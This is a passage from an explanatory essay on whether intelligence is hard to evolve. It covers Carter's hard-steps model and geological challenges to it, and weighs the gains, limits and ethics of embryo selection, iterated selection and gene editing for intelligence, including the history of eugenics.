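The gain could be smaller still, because all these lineages may have inherited the same lucky trait. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of eyes, which evolved in many lineages and look very different but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Some obscure feature of that wormlike animal's neurons may likewise have made intelligent descendants possible. They also say that nervous systems evolved only once. Later accidents may have affected several lineages too. The asteroid impact that killed the large dinosaurs gave both mammals and modern birds new opportunities, so the evolution of intelligence in crows and elephants may not be fully independent of ours, even after their lineages separated from ours. Octopuses are better evidence of independence in this respect.

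Animal intelligence may also be unable to evolve to the human level. A chess program can beat any human at chess, but nobody can easily extend its method to other tasks, and an octopus's brain might have similar limits. The first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent others from following, so the fact that no other living species has reached it is not necessarily strong evidence that the last step is difficult. Humans have driven many species to extinction and occupy the niche of the dominant tool user, though researchers still debate whether they drove out the Neanderthals.

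### Why hard steps look alike

Carter drew evidence from when intelligence appeared on Earth. He reasoned that nobody can calculate how long intelligence usually takes to evolve, so the typical time could be much shorter than the habitable life of a planet, much longer, or about the same. If it were much shorter, we would probably have appeared earlier in Earth's history. If it were about the same, a biological process would happen to take about as long as a star lasts, and Carter saw no reason why it should. He concluded that the typical time is probably much longer, so that most suitable planets never produce intelligent life.

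Carter suggested that the delay comes from a few hard steps, each of which is essential to the evolution of intelligence and takes longer, on average, than the whole time available. Researchers had used the same mathematics for cancer since 1953, according to *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). A cell needs several rare mutations to become cancerous, and doctors can sometimes infer the number from how steeply the risk of cancer rises with age.

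The economist Robin Hanson explains the model with locks. A burglar has one hour to open five locks in order, by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we only hear from burglars who succeed. In one successful run, the last three locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, which are too similar to show that the fifth lock is a hundred times as hard as the third.

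The reason is that a hard step is about equally likely to happen at any moment. If it takes a years on average, its chance of happening in any one year is about 1/a, early or late. For n hard steps, the chance of any particular set of waiting times is therefore proportional to

1/(a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

as long as the waiting times add up to less than T, the time available. The waiting times themselves do not appear in this formula. Making one step a thousand times as hard makes success a thousand times as rare, but it doesn't change when the steps happen on the planets that succeed. On those planets, the steps fall like n random points on a line. They divide T into n + 1 gaps with an average length of T/(n + 1), and the last gap is the time left once intelligence has evolved.

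### Counting the steps

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion. With n hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth did is (4.5/5.6)^n:

| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish this early |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 7 | 22% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 3 in 10 billion |

Shulman concludes that there were probably between zero and seven hard steps. Carter originally proposed only one or two, because he assumed that Earth would stay habitable for another 5 billion years, until the Sun stopped burning steadily. Later estimates of the remaining time were much shorter, which allows for more steps. Carter returned to the question in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

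The model also makes it very unlikely that more than one hard step occurred after the human and chimpanzee lineages separated about 6 million years ago. If there were five hard steps and the last one produced humans, the chance that another fell within those 6 million years is about half a percent.

One such stroke of luck remains possible, and the model puts no limit on how unlikely it was. A single hard step with odds of one in 10^1000 fits Earth's timetable as well as one with odds of one in ten. Luck that doesn't affect the timing can't be detected with the model either. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first design to appear takes over and is nearly always one that can't be extended to human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that the planets where such intelligence did evolve would then have an ordinary timetable, however few of them there were.

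### The challenge from geology

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) question whether there were any hard steps. They examine the five most commonly proposed candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and humans. Each seems to have happened only once. The average gap between them is 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 billion years.

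This spacing is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, though Mills and colleagues accept that it seems to support the model. Five points placed at random within 5.6 billion years would usually be less evenly spaced, and the gaps between them would typically have a standard deviation of about 0.8 billion years. The order and spacing of the candidates would also fit a planet that changed slowly and made new forms of life possible one after another.

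Mills and colleagues offer two other reasons why an event might seem unique. One is that evidence of other cases may have disappeared. For example, the ancestors of plants and algae acquired their photosynthetic organs from bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a single event. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, scientists would almost certainly have missed them. The other reason is that the first success may block later ones. Photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life began.

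They also answer Carter's claim that nothing obvious could have delayed us. Earth's air contained almost no oxygen for the first half of the planet's history, and reached roughly its present level only 400 to 420 million years ago. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen to live somewhere permanently, and an open fire needs about 88%. Humans could therefore have lived on Earth for only about the last 9% of its history. On this view, we arrived late because the air had too little oxygen for us earlier.

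If the geologists are right, intelligence looks easier to evolve. Counting from the time when oxygen reached its present level, humans appeared in the first 30% or so of the period in which they could live on Earth. A long series of hard steps since then would make such an early appearance unlikely. With three hard steps, only about 2% of the planets where intelligence evolves would produce it this early. But Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Nobody knows how much oxygen the first animals needed. The rise of oxygen could itself have been lucky, and it may have depended on Earth's size, composition and distance from the Sun. Telescopes could eventually test this, because oxygen-rich air should be common on old Earth-like planets if no hard steps lead to it.

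For an engineer trying to evolve intelligence on a computer, it would matter much less if Earth was lucky to develop a breathable atmosphere than if it was lucky to evolve brains. A computer doesn't need air, and brains could be easy to evolve even if a breathable atmosphere was very unlikely.

### How much of the argument survives

Under the SIA, the objection from selection effects barely weakens the evolutionary argument. It becomes practically certain that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, although it may still fail to evolve on an average planet. But this confidence comes almost entirely from the SIA itself, and almost no discovery about the history of life would change it. People who reject such confidence in the case of the presumptuous philosopher have little reason to accept it here.

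The SSA removes the argument's main support, the fact that evolution succeeded. Shulman and Bostrom think the remaining evidence gives it perhaps moderate support, which seems about right. Crows and octopuses make a barrier between simple nervous systems and clever animals unlikely, and the timetable makes a long series of recent barriers unlikely. Neither rules out a lucky design in the earliest neurons or a single very hard step from apes to humans. The second possibility would worry an AI developer more, because a system as clever as a chimpanzee might then be far from human level. Shulman says the evidence is not strong enough to override people's initial opinions, so two people who both use the SSA can reasonably disagree.

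Low odds of evolving intelligence would also raise the evolution anchor, Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP for all the computation animal brains have done, but perhaps by less than one would expect. In the hard-steps model, the chance of completing n steps in time T grows in proportion to T^n, and a simulation can keep running long after a real planet would have become uninhabitable. Suppose Earth's chance of success was one in 10^20. If success required five equally hard steps, a simulation would need to run only about 10,000 times as long as Earth's history to have a good chance, which would raise the anchor to 10^45 FLOP. If it required only one hard step, the simulation would need to run about 10^20 times as long. And if Earth's chance was one in 10^1000, even five equally hard steps would take about 10^200 times as long.

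## Whether people could direct their own cognitive evolution

The third claim about evolution and intelligence is that people could direct their own cognitive evolution. Michigan Public (2019) quotes the futurist Jamie Metzl as writing that "our selection will not be natural. It will be self-directed."

People already affect their own evolution by accident. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* gives the example of the caesarean section, which weakens selection for small heads at birth by saving mothers and babies who would once have died. The article reserves the term "intentional evolution" for technology that people use to deliberately alter the gene pool.

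### Machines, genes and copied minds

One early proposal relied on machines rather than genes. In *Human Enhancement Through Evolutionary Technology* (1967), Brodey and Lindgren asked engineers to design machines that adapt to each user. They thought ordinary machines made people more alike and less skilled, because every user had to fit the machine. An adaptive machine would learn its user's style and teach him to control it better. He would then ask more of it, and it would adapt again, so that "men evolve intelligent machines and intelligent machines evolve men". They admitted that the artificial intelligence this required did not yet exist.

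A second article, *Human Enhancement*, described some parts such systems might use. One was Lawrence Fogel's evolutionary programming, an early evolutionary algorithm whose candidates try to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Another was Douglas Engelbart's research on using computers to help people solve complex problems. Engelbart expected each improvement to create the opportunity and the need for further ones.

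Other proposals would change people's genes. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can choose among several embryos, and a scientist could edit an embryo's DNA.

Carl Shulman examined a more distant possibility in a 2010 paper on whole brain emulation, the running of a detailed copy of a particular person's brain on a computer. The owner of an emulation could copy it thousands of times, alter the copies slightly, test them and copy the best ones again. Shulman argued that competition between emulations would favour groups of copies whose members accept deletion when it helps the group. Such competition might select for loyalty more than intelligence.

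Evolution in the strict sense requires variants that differ, offspring that inherit the differences, and some variants that leave more offspring than others because of them. Only some of these proposals meet that definition:

| Proposal | What varies | What decides which variants spread | Evolution in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive machines | People's skills and machines' programs | Practice and the users' choices | Possibly for the programs, but the people are learning |
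| Choosing embryos | New combinations of the parents' genes | A genetic score | Yes, if people repeat it over generations |
| Editing embryos | Changes that a scientist picks | The scientist | No, though descendants inherit the changes |
| Selecting emulations | Altered copies of a brain | Tests, or competition for work | Yes |

Brodey and Lindgren's proposal may still matter more than the others for what people can do. Writing and computers have extended human abilities much faster than any change in genes could have. But children do not inherit the skills their parents gain by using machines, so their parents have to teach them.

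### Escaping the limits of natural selection

In *Breaking Evolution's Chains*, the philosophers Powell and Buchanan (2011) defend deliberate genetic change in general. They object to the idea that natural selection is a master engineer whose work people should leave alone. According to *The Promise of CRISPR for Human Germline Editing*, they list a dozen deficiencies of natural selection, including that it has left many poor designs in living things and that it favours survival even where that conflicts with what is best for the organism.

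An engineer could avoid some of these limits. For example, someone who knew of five genetic variants that help only in combination could put them all into an embryo, whereas the combination might never arise by natural selection. Powell and Buchanan argue that deliberate change may be morally better as well as more effective, because natural selection works by destroying life and often causes suffering on a massive scale.

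All this shows that natural selection is a poor designer by human standards, but not that people are better at designing brains, since the person with the five variants has to know what each one does. Powell and two colleagues (2012) accept a related limit on what people can reasonably hope to achieve through genetic engineering. A trait develops through interactions among many genes and the environment, so genes are not a blueprint.

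### Why have we not evolved this already?

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, offer a test for deciding when to distrust a change that evolution did not make. They call it the evolutionary optimality challenge. If a proposed change would be an improvement, why have people not already evolved to be that way? Someone who can't answer should suspect a hidden cost. They accept three kinds of answer:

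1. **Changed trade-offs.** The change would have cost too much in the past, but conditions are different now.
2. **Evolutionary restrictions.** The change would have helped our ancestors, but natural selection could not produce it, or had not had time.
3. **Value discordance.** People want something that does not help them leave descendants. Contraception is the plainest example.

Larger or more active brains do fairly well on this test. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. Our ancestors often went hungry and could not easily spare the energy for extra brain tissue. A large head was also dangerous at birth. Food is now plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section, so the benefits of a modest increase in brain growth might now outweigh the harms. Bostrom and Sandberg are more wary of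 drugs that reduce the need for sleep. Sleep saves energy, but it also has other, poorly understood functions, so nobody knows what a person would lose by sleeping less.

In an updated version, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, add that modern life rewards reading, mathematics and long periods of concentration, for which there has been little time to select. They also show how slow selection can be. A variant that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of the gene pool to half of it, or roughly a quarter of a million years. (They describe the variant as recessive, meaning that it helps only people who inherit two copies. The figure actually fits a variant that helps with every copy. A recessive one would need about 10 million generations.)

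General intelligence is a harder case. Bostrom and colleagues think it was probably somewhat useful to our ancestors too, so evolution would have partly favored what modern parents want, and they advise people to look for hidden drawbacks in such cases. Parents who choose among their own embryos get a child they could have had anyway, so a gain of a few points needs no special explanation. But a child far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived would require a very good explanation of why evolution had not already produced such people.

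Powell and Buchanan criticise an approach of this general kind in the journal version of their paper, *Breaking evolution's chains* (2011). They say it assumes that most traits exist because selection favoured them. They also say that a trait's evolutionary history is only indirect evidence of what changing it would do, and they would rather study how the relevant genes act during development. That would be better evidence, but little of it exists for intelligence, because researchers have found thousands of genetic variants associated with slightly higher test scores and don't know how most of them work.

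### Embryo selection as a genetic algorithm

Choosing embryos has the same form as a genetic algorithm:

| Genetic algorithm | Embryo selection |
|---|---|
| Genome | The embryo's DNA |
| Population | The embryos from one or more rounds of IVF |
| Crossover | The mixing of the parents' genes in eggs and sperm |
| Mutation | A few dozen new mutations in each embryo |
| Fitness function | A polygenic score |
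| Selection | The clinic transfers the embryo with the highest score |

A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results or years of schooling. The score is much like the fitness function in OneMax, except that the bits have different weights and the weights are uncertain.

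Most parents who choose an embryo complete only one round of selection. An evolutionary search needs repeated rounds, so their children would have to select among their own embryos about 30 years later. Each choice of one embryo from ten also supplies only about 3.3 bits of information.

### The gain from choosing the best

The average gain from one choice is the product of three numbers:

gain = E(n) × r × s

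E(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. For ten draws it is 1.54. The accuracy of the score, r, is its correlation with IQ. The spread among siblings, s, is about 10.6 IQ points. (It is smaller than the 15 points for the whole population because, on average, siblings differ genetically by half as much variance as unrelated people do, and 15/√2 is 10.6.)

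Shulman and Bostrom made the best-known early estimate in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014). *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports that their simulation of 10 million couples gave an average gain of 11.5 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos. The simulation assumed that predictable differences between siblings had a standard deviation of 7.5 points. That corresponds to an r of about 0.71 in the formula, an accuracy no score has ever reached. A score would have to capture every additive genetic effect to reach it, if those effects explain half of the variation in IQ.

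Real scores are much less accurate. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, puts the best available at 4.9% of the variation in IQ within families, so r is √0.049, or about 0.22. He takes 14% as the most that any score of this type could explain, from a 2022 study of siblings by Howe and colleagues. These accuracies give the following gains in IQ points:

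| Embryos to choose from | E(n) | Score explaining 4.9% | Gusev's ceiling of 14% | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 10.0 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.6 | 12.9 | 24.3 |

The gain from ten embryos at present accuracy is less than a third of what Shulman and Bostrom calculated. Other estimates are similar. Karavani and colleagues got about 2.5 IQ points in 2019, and Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives about 3 points with the best polygenic score of 2016. Advocates don't claim much more. *How to Make Superbabies*, which favours genetic enhancement, gives 6 points for ten embryos and 10.5 for a hundred, close to the figures in the column for Gusev's ceiling.

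Gwern's ceiling of about 9 points for ten embryos may be wrong. It was based on studies of unrelated people, which suggested that common genetic variants explain at least a third of the variation in test scores. Some of that third probably reflects family circumstances that correlate with certain genes, which is why the estimate from siblings is lower. But rare variants and better intelligence tests could raise the sibling estimate.

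Few couples have ten embryos to choose from, and Gusev calls ten healthy ones "quite optimistic". Gwern puts the typical number at about five, and many embryos fail to implant or don't survive freezing. When he modelled these losses for two groups of real patients, using the 2016 score, the average gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

Even 3.6 points is small for one child. Chance and environment account for most of the differences between siblings, so the child from the chosen embryo would have a higher IQ than a sibling picked at random only about 60% of the time. A person's score typically changes by 8 points on a retest a month later. The effect on a whole population would be smaller still, because most parents don't use IVF. If 10% of parents chose the best of ten embryos, which is about the most Gwern expects in the United States, the national average would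 rise by roughly a third of a point in a generation. Average IQ scores in many countries rose by about nine points per generation during much of the twentieth century without genetic selection.

Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. The larger changes they forecast depended on a technology that did not exist at the time.

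### Running the loop in a laboratory

That technology is the production of eggs and sperm from stem cells. It would allow iterated embryo selection, which Shulman first described in 2009, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum. A laboratory would repeat four steps:

1. Read the DNA of a set of embryos and pick those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, which Shulman and Bostrom thought would take six months or less.
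3. Combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Start again, until the genetic changes are large enough.

Only embryos from the last round would become children. Ten rounds in the laboratory would take about five years instead of 300, which would remove the main obstacle to breeding people selectively, the time they take to grow up. If each round added 11.5 IQ points, as with Shulman and Bostrom's perfect score, ten rounds would add 115. If each added 3.6, ten would add 36, which is still more than two standard deviations.

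These totals are only rough guides. Mixing embryos from many unrelated donors would give selection more variation to work with than a single family has, but other factors would reduce the gains. Selection uses up variation, and a laboratory that picks too few embryos in each round also loses useful variants carried only by the embryos it rejected. Mating close relatives brings harmful recessive variants together, so the laboratory would need many donors or would have to use some of its selection to remove those variants. With many donors, the final embryos would not closely resemble any one donor, and many parents want children who are related to them.

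A more basic problem is that nobody would measure intelligence during the process. For ten generations, the laboratory would rely on a score that researchers estimated from people living today. Most variants in such a score are only markers, which predict test results because people who carry them usually also carry a nearby variant that has an effect. Crossover separates some markers from those variants in every generation, so the score becomes less accurate while selection pushes it further outside the range in which anyone has checked it. Errors in the score would have years to accumulate, as loopholes did in the fitness functions of evolved robots, and the laboratory would discover them only when the children grew up.

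Scientists have bred healthy mice from eggs made out of stem cells, but nobody has done this with people. The Forum's article reports that the median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, puts the first human birth from such cells in the 2030s.

### Hsu's hundred standard deviations

Stephen Hsu, a physicist who has worked on predicting traits from DNA, extrapolated much further in the Nautilus article *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*. He wrote that improving every genetic variant that affects intelligence would raise it by very roughly 100 standard deviations, to an IQ of over 1,000.

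A simple model produces a number of this size. Suppose that 10,000 places in the genome affect intelligence by equal amounts, and that each has a better and a worse version, which are equally common. Everyone has two copies of each place, so a person is like a OneMax string of 20,000 random bits. People have 10,000 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 71. A person with all 20,000 would be 141 standard deviations above average. If genes account for half of the variation in measured IQ, this works out at 100 standard deviations of IQ, or 1,500 points.

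The arithmetic is sound as long as each variant adds the same amount regardless of which other variants a person has. Researchers have good evidence that this is roughly true within the range of living people, but that range is tiny compared with the one the arithmetic covers. Among eight billion people, we would expect the highest to be a little over six standard deviations above the average. In the model, someone six genetic standard deviations above average has about 52% of the good versions, and nobody has ever observed a person with 60%, let alone 100%.

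Height also depends on thousands of genetic variants whose effects roughly add up within the normal range. But a person 100 standard deviations above average would be almost nine metres tall, and no human skeleton or heart could support a body that size. Brains are presumably limited too, by factors such as energy, heat, signal delay and skull size. An IQ of 1,000 also has no clear meaning, because IQ tests rank people against one another and a score of 190 already corresponds to about one person in a billion.

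Hsu could reply that breeders have often bred animals far beyond anything in the original stock. At eight weeks, meat chickens of a 2005 breed weighed more than four times as much as birds of a 1957 strain raised alongside them, so selection doesn't have to stop at the edge of the existing range. But breeders weighed actual chickens in every generation, and the heavier birds are prone to lameness and heart failure. Hsu's broader argument also needs far less than 100 standard deviations. A gain of five or six would be enough to produce people as able as the most gifted in history, which is much easier to believe.

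Side effects are hard to predict because most variants affect several traits. Bostrom and colleagues mention a version of the APOE gene that seems to protect young children against diarrhoea but raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease later in life. Gwern recommends scoring embryos for many traits at once, and points out that variants linked to intelligence are generally also linked to better health. He calls this pattern uniform, which is too strong, because variants linked to higher test scores are also linked to a somewhat higher risk of autism.

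Gusev also reports an odd result from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Young and colleagues compared the effect of genetic variants in the people who carry them with the apparent effect of the same variants in their parents. For intelligence, the correlation between the two was −0.59. If this were a real effect, a variant that raised children's scores would lower the next generation's scores when those children became parents. Gusev thinks it more likely that the data are distorted in some way not yet understood. Either explanation is a reason not to select on the same scores for ten generations.

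Scores also work less well for people without European ancestry, because researchers built most of them from data on people of European ancestry. In a 2018 study of 1.1 million people, a score for education explained about 85% less variation in African Americans than in people of European descent. If the score for IQ lost as much accuracy, the gain from choosing among ten embryos would fall from 3.6 points to about 1.4.

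Hsu expected genetic prediction of intelligence to improve suddenly once researchers had about a million genomes, which he thought would take about a decade. By 2022, a genetic study of education had included three million people, yet the scores Gusev cites still explain only 3.3% of the variation in education within families and 4.9% for IQ. This is an imperfect test of Hsu's forecast, because years of schooling are a poor substitute for intelligence tests, and far fewer people have given researchers both their DNA and a good test result.

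### Screening and editing in 2025 and 2026

Companies already sell embryo screening for polygenic traits. The first baby chosen with a polygenic score was born in 2020, according to Gwern. Companies began with scores for diseases such as diabetes and schizophrenia, and by 2025 at least two American firms, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, also offered scores for intelligence. In *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, Scott Alexander compares the companies and says customers should ask whether a company has tested its score on siblings. A score can predict well in the general population by tracking which groups are better off for social reasons, but this is useless for choosing between embryos with the same parents.

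Companies usually advertise the reduction in risk, which can sound more impressive than the change in the child. Gusev calculates that choosing the best of ten embryos could cut the risk of severe obesity, a body mass index above 40, by nearly 45%. But the average index would fall by only one or two points, because many of those who avoided severe obesity would be just below 40. For cancer, which a person either has or doesn't have, the same reduction in risk would be worth much more.

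The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics said in 2024 that polygenic screening of embryos was not yet appropriate for clinical use, and British clinics are not allowed to choose embryos this way. Researchers cannot yet test whether children chosen for intelligence grow up more intelligent, because the oldest children chosen with any polygenic score are about six. The gains in the table are therefore predictions from data on adults.

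Editing is much further from use than selection. Selection can work with markers, but an editor has to change the variant that causes the effect, and researchers seldom know which variants cause differences in intelligence. In the model with 10,000 places, switching one copy to the better version adds only about 0.15 IQ points, so a gain of 15 points would take 100 correct edits. Every edit also risks damaging DNA elsewhere. Gwern says current methods can't make more than a few different edits at once.

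The only known children with edited genomes were born in China after the biophysicist He Jiankui tried to make them resistant to HIV. He announced the first births in 2018. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation he was trying to copy, other scientists condemned the experiment, and a court sent him to prison for three years. In May 2025, three international organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on editing that children would inherit. Several American start-ups announced that year that they intended to develop it anyway, to prevent disease. Peter Visscher and colleagues calculated in *Nature* in 2025 that editing a fairly small number of variants could in theory greatly reduce the risk of several common diseases. They called this still speculative but expected it to become feasible within about three decades.

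### Slow generations and failures that nobody can discard

A programmer can run a thousand generations of an evolutionary algorithm in an afternoon and delete every candidate that performs poorly. People take decades to grow up, so a couple who choose an embryo in 2026 won't know how well they chose until the 2040s. Hsu imagined a loop in which more intelligent people invent better machine learning, which then improves the next generation's genes. Each cycle would take 25 years or more, while machine learning improves every month.

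Although nobody can discard a child for having the wrong score, clinics do discard embryos, and people who believe that an embryo has a right to life object to this whatever the parents are selecting for. Even for people without that objection, an experiment with human genes lasts for somebody's whole life, and possibly the lives of that person's descendants. Selection among emulated brains would be fast enough to avoid the wait. But if an emulation is conscious, deleting the unsuccessful copies could amount to killing them, and even if the copies accepted deletion, as in Shulman's groups, that would not settle whether it was right to create them that way. Nobody is close to having this choice, as the complete map of an adult brain that scientists published in 2024 was of a fruit fly's brain.

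Another worry is that selection would make people too much alike. Farmers in nineteenth-century Ireland planted clones of one potato variety, and a single blight destroyed their crops. Powell (2010), in *The Evolutionary Biological Implications of Human Genetic Engineering*, argues that human genetic engineering is unlikely to have a similar result. Mutation and the mixing of genes would keep producing new variation despite screening, and people with similar traits can have quite different genes. This argument is convincing if parents each choose among their own few embryos, but less so if a laboratory produces large numbers of embryos from a small group of donors.

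### Whose goal?

Someone also has to choose the fitness function. Intelligence is an obvious candidate, but parents may care more about health or kindness, and a test score leaves out much of what people mean by intelligence. Some of the benefit of higher intelligence is competitive. If every child gained four points, none would rank higher among applicants for a university place, although society might still gain from better doctors and scientists.

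The philosopher Michael Sandel, quoted in Resnik and Vorhaus's *Genetic modification and genetic determinism* (2006), objects to "the drive to mastery", which he says makes parents treat a child as something to design rather than as a gift. Resnik and Vorhaus reply that such objections wrongly assume that genes determine what a person becomes. A score that explains 4.9% of the variation does give parents very little mastery. Sandel could answer that he is criticising parents' desire for mastery, whether or not they achieve it.

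Governments have tried to direct human evolution before. In the early twentieth century, supporters of eugenics, the attempt to improve the population by controlling who has children, persuaded more than 30 American states to pass sterilisation laws, under which doctors sterilised over 60,000 people. Germany sterilised about 400,000 people after the Nazis came to power. Low intelligence was one of the usual grounds, and the officials who judged it were often wrong. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck on the claim that she, her mother and her baby daughter were all "feeble-minded", though the daughter later made her school's honour roll.

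Advocates of genetic enhancement answer that eugenics was evil because it was coercive. *The effective altruist case for using genetic enhancement* says that the new methods would be voluntary and that governments which ban them are the ones interfering with reproduction. *Limits to human enhancement* quotes a stronger argument, that trying to improve ourselves "is not eugenic but expresses our fundamental human nature". On consent, advocates can add that no child agrees to its genes, whether its parents chose them or left them to chance.

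The reply about coercion is good when parents choose freely between their own embryos, which is very different from what Virginia did to Carrie Buck. It is weaker for parents who feel they have to take part because everyone else's children have an advantage, and for those who cannot afford IVF. The reply about consent is strongest for selection, where the alternative is a random choice among the same embryos. It is weaker for editing, because a scientist can introduce a harm that neither parent could have passed on.

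Parents' freedom to choose also makes it harder to say that people are directing their evolution. The *Iterated embryo selection* article cites polls in which only 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Approval may rise, as it did for IVF after the first birth in 1978. But as long as parents decide for themselves, some will select for intelligence, some will select for health and most will make no selection, so the population will have no common fitness function. A government could impose one, but it would have to overrule parents who want something else.
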